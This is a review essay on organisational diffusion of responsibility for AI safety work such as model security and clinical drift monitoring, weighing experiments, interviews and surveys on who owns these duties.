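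Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had three, 30 or 300 members. Most didn't want to do the work for its own sake, since only 27% agreed to do it for no bonus. They also understood that they could rely on others, since the share rose to 68% when the bonus depended on their own work alone. Yet in a team of 300, about 150 people were willing to do a job that needed only one. Workers who thought that somebody else would volunteer were more likely to do so themselves, the opposite of what game theory predicts. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people don't want to look lazy, even to themselves, when they believe their co-workers are helping.

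They also suspected that the purpose of the work mattered, and tested this with another 338 people. When they said that nobody would use the extra ratings, 72% volunteered in teams of three and 55% in teams of 30. When they stressed that the ratings were for research, 73% and 64% did, a drop small enough to be chance. With about 85 people in each condition, the experiment can't show that the two drops really differ, so it doesn't establish that safety work, which plainly has a purpose, is immune to diffusion of responsibility.

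Someone also explained the task to the workers and asked each of them to do it, an advantage that people in organisations often lack. At the imagined hospital, nobody has asked the IT department or the clinicians whether they would run the recheck. These results suggest that a direct request may be more effective than the theory implies, at least for a task that takes about 15 minutes.

### Telling the responsible doctor

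A closer parallel to a cross-cutting duty is the follow-up of medical tests whose results arrive after the patient has gone home. By then the hospital doctor has moved on to other patients, and the family doctor may not know about the test. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge*, a 2026 paper, describes a hospital team that sent a child home without knowing that a urine culture was still in progress. The culture grew bacteria, nobody followed it up, and several days later the child came back with sepsis and needed intensive care before recovering.

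*Implementation and Evaluation of an Automated Email Notification System* (Dalal, Schnipper and colleagues, 2012) describes a program meant to close this gap at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Hospital policy already made the senior doctor who discharged the patient responsible for test results that arrived after discharge. The program identified that doctor, checked every night for new results and emailed them to the doctor, with a copy to the family doctor if he or she belonged to the hospital's network. The team had learned from an earlier, failed system that the hospital must settle who is responsible before any software can help.

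The researchers randomly assigned doctors to receive the emails or not, and surveyed them three days after the last result for each of 441 patients. Among the hospital doctors who replied, 76% of those in the email group knew about the results, compared with 38% of the others. For family doctors, the figures were 57% and 33%. The emails also seemed to help with results that called for action. With the emails, 59% of hospital doctors knew about these results, compared with 29% without, but there were too few such results to rule out chance.

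In a second trial, the team examined whether doctors acted on the results. Independent reviewers identified 253 results that needed action and searched the patients' records for evidence of it. They found it for 60.7% of results in the email group and 56.3% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The emails cut the median time to a recorded action from 14 days to nine. But about 40% of the 253 results had no recorded follow-up, although some doctors may have acted without writing it down.

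The policy named the same owner in both groups, so the trials tested the effect of giving that owner timely information rather than the effect of naming one. Naming a doctor didn't guarantee that the work was done, and reminding the doctor did little except speed it up. Doctors also acted on results more often than the awareness figure suggests. Without emails, doctors acted on 56% of the important results in the second trial, yet only 29% of hospital doctors in the first had known about such results. Perhaps they found out after the survey, or a colleague dealt with the result.

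An automatic alert also needs someone responsible for it. The hospital shut down the email system while moving to new record software, which annoyed doctors who had come to rely on it, according to *Tests Pending at Discharge and the Need for Action* from CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals.

Sending an alert to more people can make it less likely that anyone acts on it. Hardeep Singh and colleagues tracked electronic alerts about critical scan results and found that 92 (7.7%) had no timely follow-up. Doctors had opened many of these alerts, and opening one made little difference to whether anybody acted on it. *Some critical alerts for imaging tests are ignored, study shows*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that 53 of the 92 had gone to at least two doctors. The odds of a missed follow-up were about twice as high for alerts with two recipients,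 and Singh's team suggested that each doctor may have thought the other was responsible. The odds were almost 90% lower when the radiologist also spoke to a doctor about the result.

Singh's team didn't assign alerts at random, so those with two recipients may have concerned patients whose care was already more complicated. In Boston, by contrast, among patients whose family doctors were in the network and so could receive a copy, doctors acted on 70% of important results with the emails and 50% without. The copy may have informed the family doctor without making the hospital doctor's duty ambiguous, because the Boston policy had already settled who was responsible. This explanation is only a guess based on one subgroup in one hospital.

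### A checklist for three professions

Surgical teams provide evidence about a written procedure shared by several professions. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items and requires the team to stop before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. At the second stop, everyone gives their name and role. The surgeon then describes the critical steps and expected blood loss, the anaesthetist raises any concerns about the patient, and the nurses confirm that the equipment is sterile. The checklist addresses both missing knowledge and diffusion of responsibility, because it gives each profession something to tell the others and specifies who has to say it.

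In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a checklist at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery beforehand with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

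The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to the checklist. It is also unclear how much was due to better cooperation, because three of the four hospitals in poorer countries hadn't routinely given preventive antibiotics in the operating theatre, and two hadn't routinely monitored patients' blood oxygen during surgery. Adding those steps alone could have saved lives. Haynes and colleagues couldn't measure how often teams held the introductions and briefings, the part that depends most on professions talking to each other.

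Ontario later made checklists compulsory in its hospitals. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues reported that neither deaths nor complications had fallen significantly there. Defenders of the checklist blamed the way hospitals had introduced it. The eight pilot hospitals had received more help. Each needed a local leader and the support of its management to take part. The researchers told the leaders where their hospitals were falling short, helped to train staff and visited every site. Each hospital also started with no more than four operating theatres. A legal requirement can lead a hospital to report that it uses a checklist without giving it any of this support.

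Poor implementation is unlikely to be the full explanation, however. At the four pilot hospitals in rich countries, one of them in Toronto, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance, so the pilot did not establish that the checklist saves lives in places like Ontario. Complications at the same four hospitals fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, which is harder to reconcile with Urbach's results. Better implementation may explain the difference, but so may the choice of hospitals whose managers already wanted the project to succeed.

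The pilot is also a limited guide to AI duties because every site started with a leader who wanted the change and managers who had agreed to it. The results don't show what a shared procedure achieves where people lack authority. Even with that support, staff completed all six tracked safety steps for only 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%.

### How much carries over to AI organisations

None of these experiments involved an AI team. The bystanders and game players were mostly strangers who had a few minutes to do something any one of them could do alone. Colleagues can talk to each other, which ought to make diffusion of responsibility easier to avoid. But job descriptions and old habits can also lead them to believe that a task belongs to someone else.

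A cross-cutting duty also needs more than one volunteer. Kopányi-Peuker describes a 1993 study by Murnighan and colleagues that asked people whether they would volunteer in imaginary situations. They were more willing when the group needed more volunteers. This is mildly encouraging for duties that need both a statistician and a clinician, but the participants' decisions had no real consequences for them.

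The experiments also leave out most of the factors in the authority and incentive explanations. Darley and Latané's students didn't need permission to leave the room, and reporting the seizure didn't expose their university to an expensive repair. So the experiments can show that diffusion of responsibility is real, but not how often a hospital fails to recheck its score because of diffusion rather than a missing budget or a reluctant executive.

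The test-result trials probably carry over best, because they followed professionals doing their ordinary jobs. They give little reason to expect that a hospital could solve the problem by emailing its chief medical information officer whenever the risk score's accuracy dropped. The officer might learn of the drop sooner and still do nothing. Alerts are also harder to produce for AI models. A laboratory produces a late test result whether or not anyone is waiting for it, but an accuracy figure doesn't exist until somebody has compared the scores with what happened to the patients. The hospital would therefore need someone to do much of the neglected work before it could send the first alert.

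## What practitioners say in interviews

The experiments mostly left out budgets, deadlines and managers, but interviewers can ask about them. The answers need careful interpretation, because people don't always know what influenced them. The students in Darley and Latané's experiment denied that the other listeners had made any difference. Still, an engineer who says model security is the IT department's job is reporting a belief about who owns it, and that belief affects what gets done even if it's wrong.

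### Who defends the model

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and their Microsoft colleagues asked 28 organisations how they protected their machine-learning models from attack. At each one they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of securing its computer systems, so they heard from both professions that share this duty.

All 28 organisations interviewed said that AI security mattered to their business. Yet of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 did not secure their models. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem, all of them large organisations or government bodies.

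Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial attacks. One security analyst, who worried more about fraudulent emails and malware, thought such attacks looked "futuristic". Engineers usually build models with free software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and many analysts assumed that companies the size of Google and Facebook would already have tested their libraries against these attacks. Ten organisations used ready-made machine learning from a cloud provider, and one respondent expected the provider to have made it robust.

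This belief fits both the knowledge and the diffusion explanations. The analysts left the work to someone else, but only because they misunderstood what the libraries did. If that misunderstanding were the whole problem, a plain warning in the libraries' documentation should have been enough to get security teams to act.

In some organisations the developer and the security specialist were on the same team or were the same person. Someone who does both jobs can't leave the work to the other profession, so these organisations should have done better if the main problem was each profession waiting for the other. Siva Kumar and colleagues give no separate results for them. The sample had no startups, and 22 of the 28 organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. Organisations in these fields should be better prepared than most, so the situation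 elsewhere was probably worse.

The Microsoft team wanted the industry to extend the Security Development Lifecycle to machine learning. The lifecycle is a set of security steps for each stage of writing software, which Microsoft developed after a computer worm exploited a one-line error in its server software in 2001. The following January, the company paired its security experts with developers to fix known bugs. The pairing let specialists learn from each other, but the company had to stop developing new software for two months to make time for it.

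### "Not my problem, actually"

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, to find out why people who build models don't defend them. They recruited all but one through Upwork, a freelancing site, and left security out of the job offer to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half of the interviewees had never heard of adversarial attacks, and only one had put a defence in place.

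Some interviewees who had heard of these attacks misunderstood how they work. An attacker can often work out an input that fools a model without any inside access, but one engineer, whose company let outsiders send inputs to its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems first. A data science manager in banking trusted the security team as the first line of defence, although a dishonest client with an ordinary account might extract private data by querying the model. Several interviewees formed misconceptions like these minutes after the researchers had defined the attacks, and needed a detailed discussion to clear them up, so a warning in the documentation would probably not have been enough.

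When asked who should defend the models, the interviewees variously suggested security programmers, web developers, IT staff and the owner of the company. These answers look like diffusion of responsibility, but the same people often gave other reasons too. The engineer who said that security was "not my problem, actually" also said that project schedules were so short that nobody had the time or energy to build defences. The interviewee who would have held the company's owner responsible for a breach had removed private information from a dataset without being asked. The number of interviewees who support each explanation therefore depends on which of their statements are counted.

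The way companies divided the work made some attacks hard for anyone to see. A company has to catch doctored training examples while collecting data or training the model, but the damage appears only when the model is in use. At many of the interviewees' companies, separate teams handled these stages and knew little about each other's work. Several data scientists assumed the data they received was safe because it came from inside the company, without knowing whether anyone had checked it. The banking manager had never worked on a project with the security team.

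Defences against attacks on machine learning also cost money. One interviewee, who worked for a defence contractor, estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year. Another said that a bank would refuse any defence that made its model less accurate, because errors lose the bank money. The defence contractor's team was unusual because it had colleagues who specialised in these attacks, and it raised the subject even when clients didn't. It also saw attacks all the time. The team most willing to do the work was one that expected to suffer if nobody did it, as the volunteer's dilemma would predict.

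Mink and colleagues warn that people on Upwork may not represent the profession. Freelancers may also be more accustomed than permanent staff to doing only what a contract lists, which would make them more likely to call security someone else's job.

### What has changed since 2020

Written guidance has improved. *SecMLOps* (2026) lists security tasks for named roles, from the data scientists who train a model to the engineers who keep it running. Cloud providers now publish documents that divide security duties between themselves and their customers, and Microsoft has had one for AI since 2024.

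An early attempt to divide these duties among professions shows why it's difficult. In *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) assigned a profession to each place where an attacker could interfere with a deployed model. For example, network security staff would protect the channel that carries data to the model, while data scientists would test the model for hidden faults planted before installation. They found that several of the defences researchers had designed for models were no use to network security staff. Roles are clearer on paper than they were in 2020, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have added more of them to coordinate. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) names eight groups that may have to fix a weakness, including data engineers, safety teams, compliance officers and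 human operators.

Appel (2025) reviewed the research in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* and found that practitioners' awareness of security was still generally low. In one of the reviewed studies, by Boenisch and colleagues, almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had heard of none of the common attacks the researchers mentioned.

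*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals online instead of interviewing them. Those with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about adversarial attacks, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with, so the survey is weak evidence that only one of the two professions sees the threat. The researchers recruited some of the 12 at a cybersecurity conference in 2023, so the answers are older than the publication date suggests.

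In a second part of the study, 15 students tried two short exercises, including one in which they sabotaged a chatbot by feeding it bad training data. Afterwards, more of them rejected the idea that machine learning and security are unrelated. A little practice may therefore teach students things that a definition doesn't, at least when they have volunteered as security enthusiasts.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with staff in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intruders, about using LLMs in their work. Many admitted that they didn't understand what the models could do, and one asked who would be responsible if an LLM made a mistake.

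According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, still often leave security to vague instructions to the model or to users who can't fully judge the risks. The paper recommends protections that developers can plug in without becoming security experts. Several of Mink's interviewees had wished for such protections, and the analysts of 2020 believed they already had them. None of these later works repeated the Microsoft team's questions, so they provide no newer figure to compare with the 22 organisations out of 25.

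### The responsibility vacuum in hospitals

Lack of knowledge explains much less of the problem in hospitals. Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 experts. Ten were clinical informaticists, who work on the information systems that doctors and nurses use, and the others were five legal and ethics experts, three computer scientists and three clinicians. Nearly all talked about drift or faults in a model's data or design, and most could describe a particular failure, which staff had usually discovered by chance. At one institution, a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

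Monitoring was mostly improvised. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody monitored anything, and that the hospital then decided to check each model at least once a year. Another informaticist's team regularly calculated drift and retrained models that moved outside set limits. But Owens and colleagues found no structured, well-resourced maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals building their own AI.

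They describe the tasks in this responsibility vacuum as "unclaimed, undervalued, and inconsistently performed", which covers more than tasks with no owner. It also includes work that is done only some of the time, as in a hospital where a keen informaticist checks the models whenever there is time. Such arrangements are fragile, partly because of pay. One informaticist described training junior engineers who then left for better jobs, taking their knowledge of the models with them.

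When Owens and colleagues asked who should do the monitoring, interviewees often suggested someone else and then explained why that person couldn't do it either. A machine-learning researcher didn't think it was a researcher's role to make sure a model worked well in a hospital. The researcher considered the hospital's IT team but thought it was already overwhelmed by old software, and concluded that hospitals might need to create a new, well-paid job. A legal expert objected to relying on doctors to catch a model's errors, comparing it to sending every footballer except the goalkeeper off the pitch.

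These answers differ from ordinary diffusion of responsibility because the machine-learning researcher didn't expect anyone else to act and thought no existing group had both the skills and the time. That is closer to the authority explanation, which covers missing budgets as well as missing power. The evidence is also mostly second-hand, since only the machine-learning researcher, of the people quoted on this point, turned the work down on behalf of their own profession. Computer scientists made the claims that IT departments were too busy, and the sample had no category for hospital IT staff, who might have disagreed.

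Training wouldn't supply some of the knowledge that was still missing. One informaticist imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women. A nurse might notice this with one patient, and another nurse with a different patient months later, but each case would seem isolated. Somebody would have to collect the nurses' observations before anyone could see the pattern.

A computer scientist who was unsure how to govern AI recommended assembling a team of different stakeholders, partly so that if they got it wrong they could "share the blame together". Including patients and nurses may well improve a decision, but the computer scientist also saw an advantage in the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of blaming anyone for a decision that many people made.

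### Did hospitals prefer not to know?

Owens and colleagues don't think this gap in responsibility is an accident. They apply McGoey's idea of strategic ignorance and argue that institutions benefit from not knowing when their AI fails, because this protects them from liability and regulators.

The interviews support part of this argument. One informaticist said that people know very well about the bias in their models but don't want to be "left behind". Another was frightened by developers who thought they could break things first and fix them later, and described being asked in a meeting why they cared so much about bias. These accounts are good evidence that people knew of the risks and gave them lower priority.

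The interview quotes reveal a motive for moving fast. A hospital in a hurry neglects monitoring because its staff are busy with the next launch. It would presumably accept a free recheck, while a strategically ignorant hospital would refuse one. None of the quoted interviewees describes a manager who refused such an offer, cancelled an audit or worried about creating evidence for a lawsuit. Owens and colleagues base their account of the liability motive on earlier research by McGoey and by Heimer, who studied HIV clinics.

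Hospitals can be strategically ignorant about drift even if everybody knows it happens, because managers can know that models in general drift and still avoid finding out whether their own hospital's model has. McGoey's theory would lead us to expect that combination, but a hospital with no analyst to spare would look the same.

Several details fit a shortage of time and skill better than fear of liability. Many interviewees wanted a more formal system of monitoring, and the chief medical informatics officer's hospital had started annual checks and wanted better ones. One interviewee remarked that healthcare is bad at ongoing monitoring in general, so hospitals may be treating AI as they treat everything else. Fear of liability could also explain that older habit, but the interviews don't explore this.

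The sample was poorly suited to testing for strategic ignorance. Everyone in it did some academic research, and people who study AI are unlikely to gain the most from a lack of monitoring. An executive who preferred not to know would also have good reason not to tell a researcher. The lack of any admission is therefore only weak evidence against strategic ignorance, which remains a reasonable suspicion.

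### Radiologists who accept the duty

For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 weren't monitoring their AI, but this shouldn't be counted as ten neglected duties, because the main reason was that many of their projects were still in an early trial phase and not yet in regular use.

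The radiologists generally thought hospitals and vendors should share responsibility, and several put most of it on the hospital because doctors have a duty of care to their patients. One said vendors shouldn't be left to "mark their own homework". The radiologists most often lacked time. One had worked on AI projects without pay or any reduction in other duties. Another thought a project needed a champion to succeed because the amount of work was "unbelievable".

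Hospitals also had difficulty sharing the work of monitoring with vendors. One American radiologist said the vendor had suggested no way to monitor the product and had set up no channel for feedback. Vendors who do want to help may need patient data that a hospital's privacy rules prevent it from sharing. In that case neither can do the whole check, because the vendor doesn't know what happened to the patients and the hospital doesn't know how the model works.

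Asking everyone to contribute a little didn't work well either. Some systems have a button for radiologists to record whether they agree with the AI. The interviewees said that some colleagues press it and others don't, and that people tend to press it when the AI is wrong. This makes it impossible to calculate a reliable error rate. One added that an extra click for every scan defeats the purpose of a product meant to save time.

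The contrast with the hospital experts probably has a lot to do with who was interviewed. Owens and colleagues mostly heard from informaticists and academics about a problem across many hospitals, whereas Chow and colleagues asked clinicians with an interest in AI about their own projects. The interviewer in the second study already knew nine of the 16 participants professionally and worked for a radiology AI company at the time, although he told participants he was interviewing them as a master's student. Some may have been more polite about vendors, or keener to sound responsible, than they would have been with a stranger.

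Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 staff at one English NHS trust, 28 of them clinicians, for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for what happened to their patients, but they relied on systems whose reasoning they couldn't inspect, so they lacked the means to exercise that responsibility.

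### Ethics staff without authority

Several large technology companies have hired people to look for harm in their AI products. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked in such jobs. They understood the task, had it in their job descriptions and usually found their colleagues friendly. But they couldn't require a change before a product launched, and they often had no money to replace or relabel a faulty dataset.

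Product managers controlled the schedule and the resources. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to defend the team if it got in the way. An intern had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it, but never saw strong enough evidence. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams.

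Ethics staff also had trouble putting their concerns in terms engineers could use. When they showed engineers how to measure a model's performance for different groups of people, the engineers wanted to know what score counted as a pass, and often there was no clear answer. One ethics worker had learned to avoid words like "fairness" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. That got people to listen, but it can't have helped much when the ethical choice was to launch later or not to use AI at all.

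Appointing ethics staff sometimes encouraged others to do less, which is a risk of naming an owner who can't do the job alone. Some product teams regarded the work as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of it to the ethics staff, even though the product teams were the ones who understood the model.

Taking on these duties could also put a worker's career at risk. One man left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he realised that if a problem appeared close to a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower and would have no protection. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

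Ali and colleagues also interviewed four people who worked in machine learning but not in ethics. One, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because every product team had its own standards and the company reviewed each launch. He denied ever noticing an ethical problem with a product around its launch, though academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. His account comes closer to strategic ignorance than anything quoted from the hospitals, but a single interview isn't enough to tell whether he was avoiding bad news or sincerely trusted the company's reviews.

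The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and four participants refused to be recorded. It's hard to say which way this biases the results, because people with a grievance may have been keener to talk, while those with the most serious stories may have been too frightened.

### Someone else in the supply chain

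While ethics staff wanted more say over products, many engineers were content with less. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily accepted that AI could do harm, but they usually thought preventing it was the job of someone earlier or later in the process.

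Practitioners placed responsibility differently depending on their own position. One who made general-purpose tools compared this to building a machine that makes pipes, which a customer might turn into gun barrels. Another had assembled a translation demonstration from existing components. He didn't take full responsibility for the components, because he hadn't made them, or for biased translations, because the client who deployed the system would be ultimately responsible. A technical lead who built virtual-reality training for the defence industry was much closer to the users, but he was glad that the program managers dealt with them so that he didn't have to.

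Software engineers divide large programs into modules so that a person can use one without knowing how it works inside, and nobody could build a modern AI system otherwise. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus argue that this also splits up the knowledge needed to judge whether a system will do harm, which makes it harder for anyone to feel responsible. If they are right, the knowledge and diffusion explanations are compatible here, because missing knowledge helps to diffuse responsibility. A general ethics course wouldn't help the translation engineer much, because he lacked information about how a particular client would use the system.

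Other practitioners described a lack of time or permission. One had no hours set aside for responsible AI because nobody senior had asked for it. A user-experience researcher thought that somebody who talked to customers might fill in the company's ethics assessment better than an engineer would, but it wasn't his role. A third, who worked on body scanners, felt that answering the assessment's questions about the wider business would exceed his authority. At another company, executives cancelled two of a team's large contracts on ethical grounds without involving the engineers in the decision, then announced it to the staff.

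A few engineers did look beyond their own module. One woman inspected the videos a client had sent to train an "object tracking" system and saw garment workers who started at six in the morning and finished at nine at night. She realised the system might report their rest breaks as idleness. Her team kept delaying the project until the client went away.

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) had already found that developers who were committed to preventing harm still left the main responsibility to their users, although one who worked on healthcare AI felt personally responsible for some users' well-being. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) similarly describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company in the chain can plausibly blame another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) makes a similar point but takes it from Widder and Nafus, and *No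 One to Blame* (2026) cites Cooper and colleagues for the related claim that sharing responsibility dilutes it. Agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks because some of them repeat earlier work.

Neither Widder and Nafus nor Ali and colleagues name the companies involved, so readers can't tell whether any of the interviewees worked for the laboratories that train the most capable models. Both studies came out by mid-2023, so they may describe those laboratories poorly today.

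### Which explanation fits which study

The table shows the explanation that each study supports best and the main reason for doubt.

| Study | Who took part | Best-supported explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Developers and security staff at 28 organisations | Knowledge, with some diffusion | No separate results where one person did both jobs |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 data scientists and engineers | Knowledge, with some diffusion and lack of time | All but one recruited on a freelancing site |
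| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals, by survey | Knowledge, weakly | Almost everyone had worked in machine learning |
| Owens and colleagues | 21 experts on hospital AI | Authority, and an incentive to launch quickly | Liability motive comes from theory, not from the interviews |
| Chow and colleagues | 16 radiologists | Authority, mainly lack of time | Many projects not yet in regular use |
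| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly ethics staff | Authority and incentive | Only four people from outside ethics work |
| Widder and Nafus | 27 AI engineers | Diffusion, partly caused by divided knowledge | No interviews with the clients they relied on |

The interviewees' explanations match their jobs quite closely. Model builders who had never studied security cited a lack of knowledge, and ethics staff with no power cited their lack of power. Each group may have been right about its own obstacle, but people also tend to prefer explanations that don't make them look bad. Interviewees can easily say there wasn't enough time, while it's a little embarrassing to admit they assumed a colleague would do the work, and an executive who admitted to avoiding bad news might end up in court. Interviews therefore probably overstate the importance of time and knowledge and understate the importance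 of incentives.

The samples are also small, and the researchers often found people through personal contacts or referrals. Such interviews can show that an obstacle exists, but not how common it is. Several teams stopped interviewing when new conversations produced no new themes. This is a reasonable rule for learning what one kind of person thinks, but it doesn't show what the kinds of people they didn't interview think. For example, interviewing ten more informaticists wouldn't have told Owens and colleagues how a hospital's finance director decides what to fund.

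The Microsoft team had the most promising design for telling the explanations apart, because the team interviewed both professions at the same organisation. An interviewer could ask each profession separately who protects the model and compare the answers. If each names the other, the likely problem is diffusion of responsibility. If they agree on a person who turns out to have no budget, it is probably a lack of authority, and if neither has heard of the attacks, it is probably a lack of knowledge. The same questions would work for a hospital's IT department and its doctors.

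## What surveys and publication counts show

Estimating how often a duty has no owner requires larger surveys than these interview studies. The surveys published so far give only a rough idea, because most ask who is accountable but not whether that person has the means to act. They also usually ask about "AI governance" in general instead of a specific task, such as rechecking a risk score.

### Who is accountable in companies

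For a report published in October 2026, IANS and Artico Search asked 514 chief information security officers (CISOs), who run their companies' computer security, which executive was accountable for AI governance. Between 15% and 19% said that no single executive was, according to *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026). *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) puts the bottom of the range at 14%. In companies with an accountable executive, the usual choice depended on company size.

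| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | Most common owners | Share naming the CISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | CISO (26%), chief information officer (20%) | 26% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | Chief information officer (38%) | 11% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%), chief information officer (18%) | 7% |

The group of largest companies gave only 73 answers, so a share of about 17% has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way. The chief AI officer's lead over the chief information officer is about three respondents. The fall in the CISO's share from 26% to 7% is too large to be explained by chance.

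That fall matters for the diffusion explanation. If every company gave AI governance to the same executive, a new employee or a supplier would know whom to ask. Because companies assign it so differently, a security chief who moves to a bigger employer and everybody else there could easily assume that somebody else has the job.

"No single executive" doesn't always mean that no one owns the duty, since a committee with a budget and a strict chair might do it well. A company with an accountable executive may still handle the duty badly, and IANS and Artico's figures don't show whether that executive has staff, data or the power to stop a launch. Many of the new posts are also combined with another job. Of the companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, 65% had a head of AI security, but only 18% had made it a separate job. Hinton reports that among companies with revenue under $1 billion,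 6% had a separate post and 38% combined it with another. Coker mentions only the 6%, which makes the role look much rarer in small companies than it is.

Both sponsors benefit if companies decide they need new security leaders, because IANS sells security research and advice and Artico recruits security executives. IANS Research and Artico Search (2025) based the previous edition on IANS's surveys of pay, budgets and careers. If they did the same in 2026, the respondents were people willing to fill in a salary survey, who may not be typical.

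IANS and Artico also asked 113 CISOs how risky they thought AI was. Those with mature AI security programmes rated the current risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, against 7.8 for those with immature ones (Lagonsin, 2026, *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*). Clear ownership of AI governance was one of the factors associated with confidence about the next two years. But a well-run company is likely to have both a clear owner and a confident CISO, and the ratings don't measure whether anyone successfully attacked the company's models.

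### Different people give different answers

Other surveys found different people in charge. Security Magazine reports a survey by Acuvity, an AI security company, in which chief information officers led AI security at 29% of companies, followed by chief data officers at 17% and infrastructure teams at 15%. Chief information security officers came fourth at 14.5%. In research by BSI, the British standards body, 31% of chief executives said they were primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk.

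These results don't strictly contradict each other, because securing a model, governing AI and deciding how much to spend on it are different jobs. But respondents may also tend to name themselves or their own department. Questioning more than one person at each company, as the Microsoft team did, would show how often colleagues agree.

BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) finds little evidence that any one arrangement, whether a chief AI officer, a council or ownership by each business unit, works better than the others. That conclusion suits BSI, which sells training and certification for an AI management standard that doesn't require a dedicated AI executive. It is probably still correct, since none of these surveys links the choice of owner to the number of failures.

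Company documents show much less evidence of clear responsibility for AI than executives report. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers the public disclosures of 2,972 companies. A language model extracted answers from their annual reports, policies and web pages, but only where the text stated them explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. Only 15.4% said they could trace the ethical impacts of their AI systems to a responsible person or organisation, and 2.7% reported a formal registry of their models. Without some list of its models, a company will find it hard to give each one an owner.

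Some of the other 84.6% may have someone responsible but not publish their internal job descriptions. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO treat silence as insufficient information, not as proof that nobody is responsible. They also found that 40% of companies reported oversight by a board or committee, far more than could trace responsibility to anyone. That gap could mean that boards oversee work nobody does, but a board committee is also easier to describe in an annual report than the person who checks a model each year.

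### The 73% figure

An often-repeated statistic is that 73% of organisations have internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. It comes from a March 2026 press release by HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security products. The press release gives the sample as 250 IT and security leaders, but HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the web page offering the full report, credits "500+ security professionals". HiddenLayer doesn't explain in the press release how it found its respondents or exactly what it asked them.

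HiddenLayer (2024) reported that 76% of organisations had an ongoing "internal debate" about which teams should control AI security. The release's printed date must be a mistake, because it looks back on the whole of 2024. The next edition put the figure at 73% and called the debate a "conflict". If the question stayed the same, the drop is small enough to be chance, and only the description became more dramatic.

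Even if the 73% figure were reliable, it wouldn't measure unowned duties. Two teams that both want the AI security budget are in conflict over ownership, which is nearly the opposite of each team leaving the work to the other. Abbott's theory of professions predicts that professions will compete for work that brings money and prestige. Debate over ownership may also be a healthy sign, since it means people have noticed that the question is open.

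### Hospitals with several accountable bodies

Very few US hospitals that use predictive AI report that nobody is accountable for evaluating it. In September 2025 the US government published results from a 2024 survey of hospital information technology, which the American Hospital Association runs with government funding. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 74% said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Two-thirds named a special committee or task force, 60% named department heads and 55% named a senior executive. Only 3% chose "none of the above", and some of those may have had an accountable person who wasn't on the list.

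Most (79%) also reported evaluating or monitoring at least some of their models after installation, but only 58% did so for all or most of them. This is better than the hospital interviews suggest, but "evaluated or monitored" could mean a single check in the first month.

Another 18% didn't know whether anyone did this, and the remaining 3% or so said that nobody did. No more than 3% of hospitals lacked an accountable body, so at least 15% had one but didn't know whether the work was happening.

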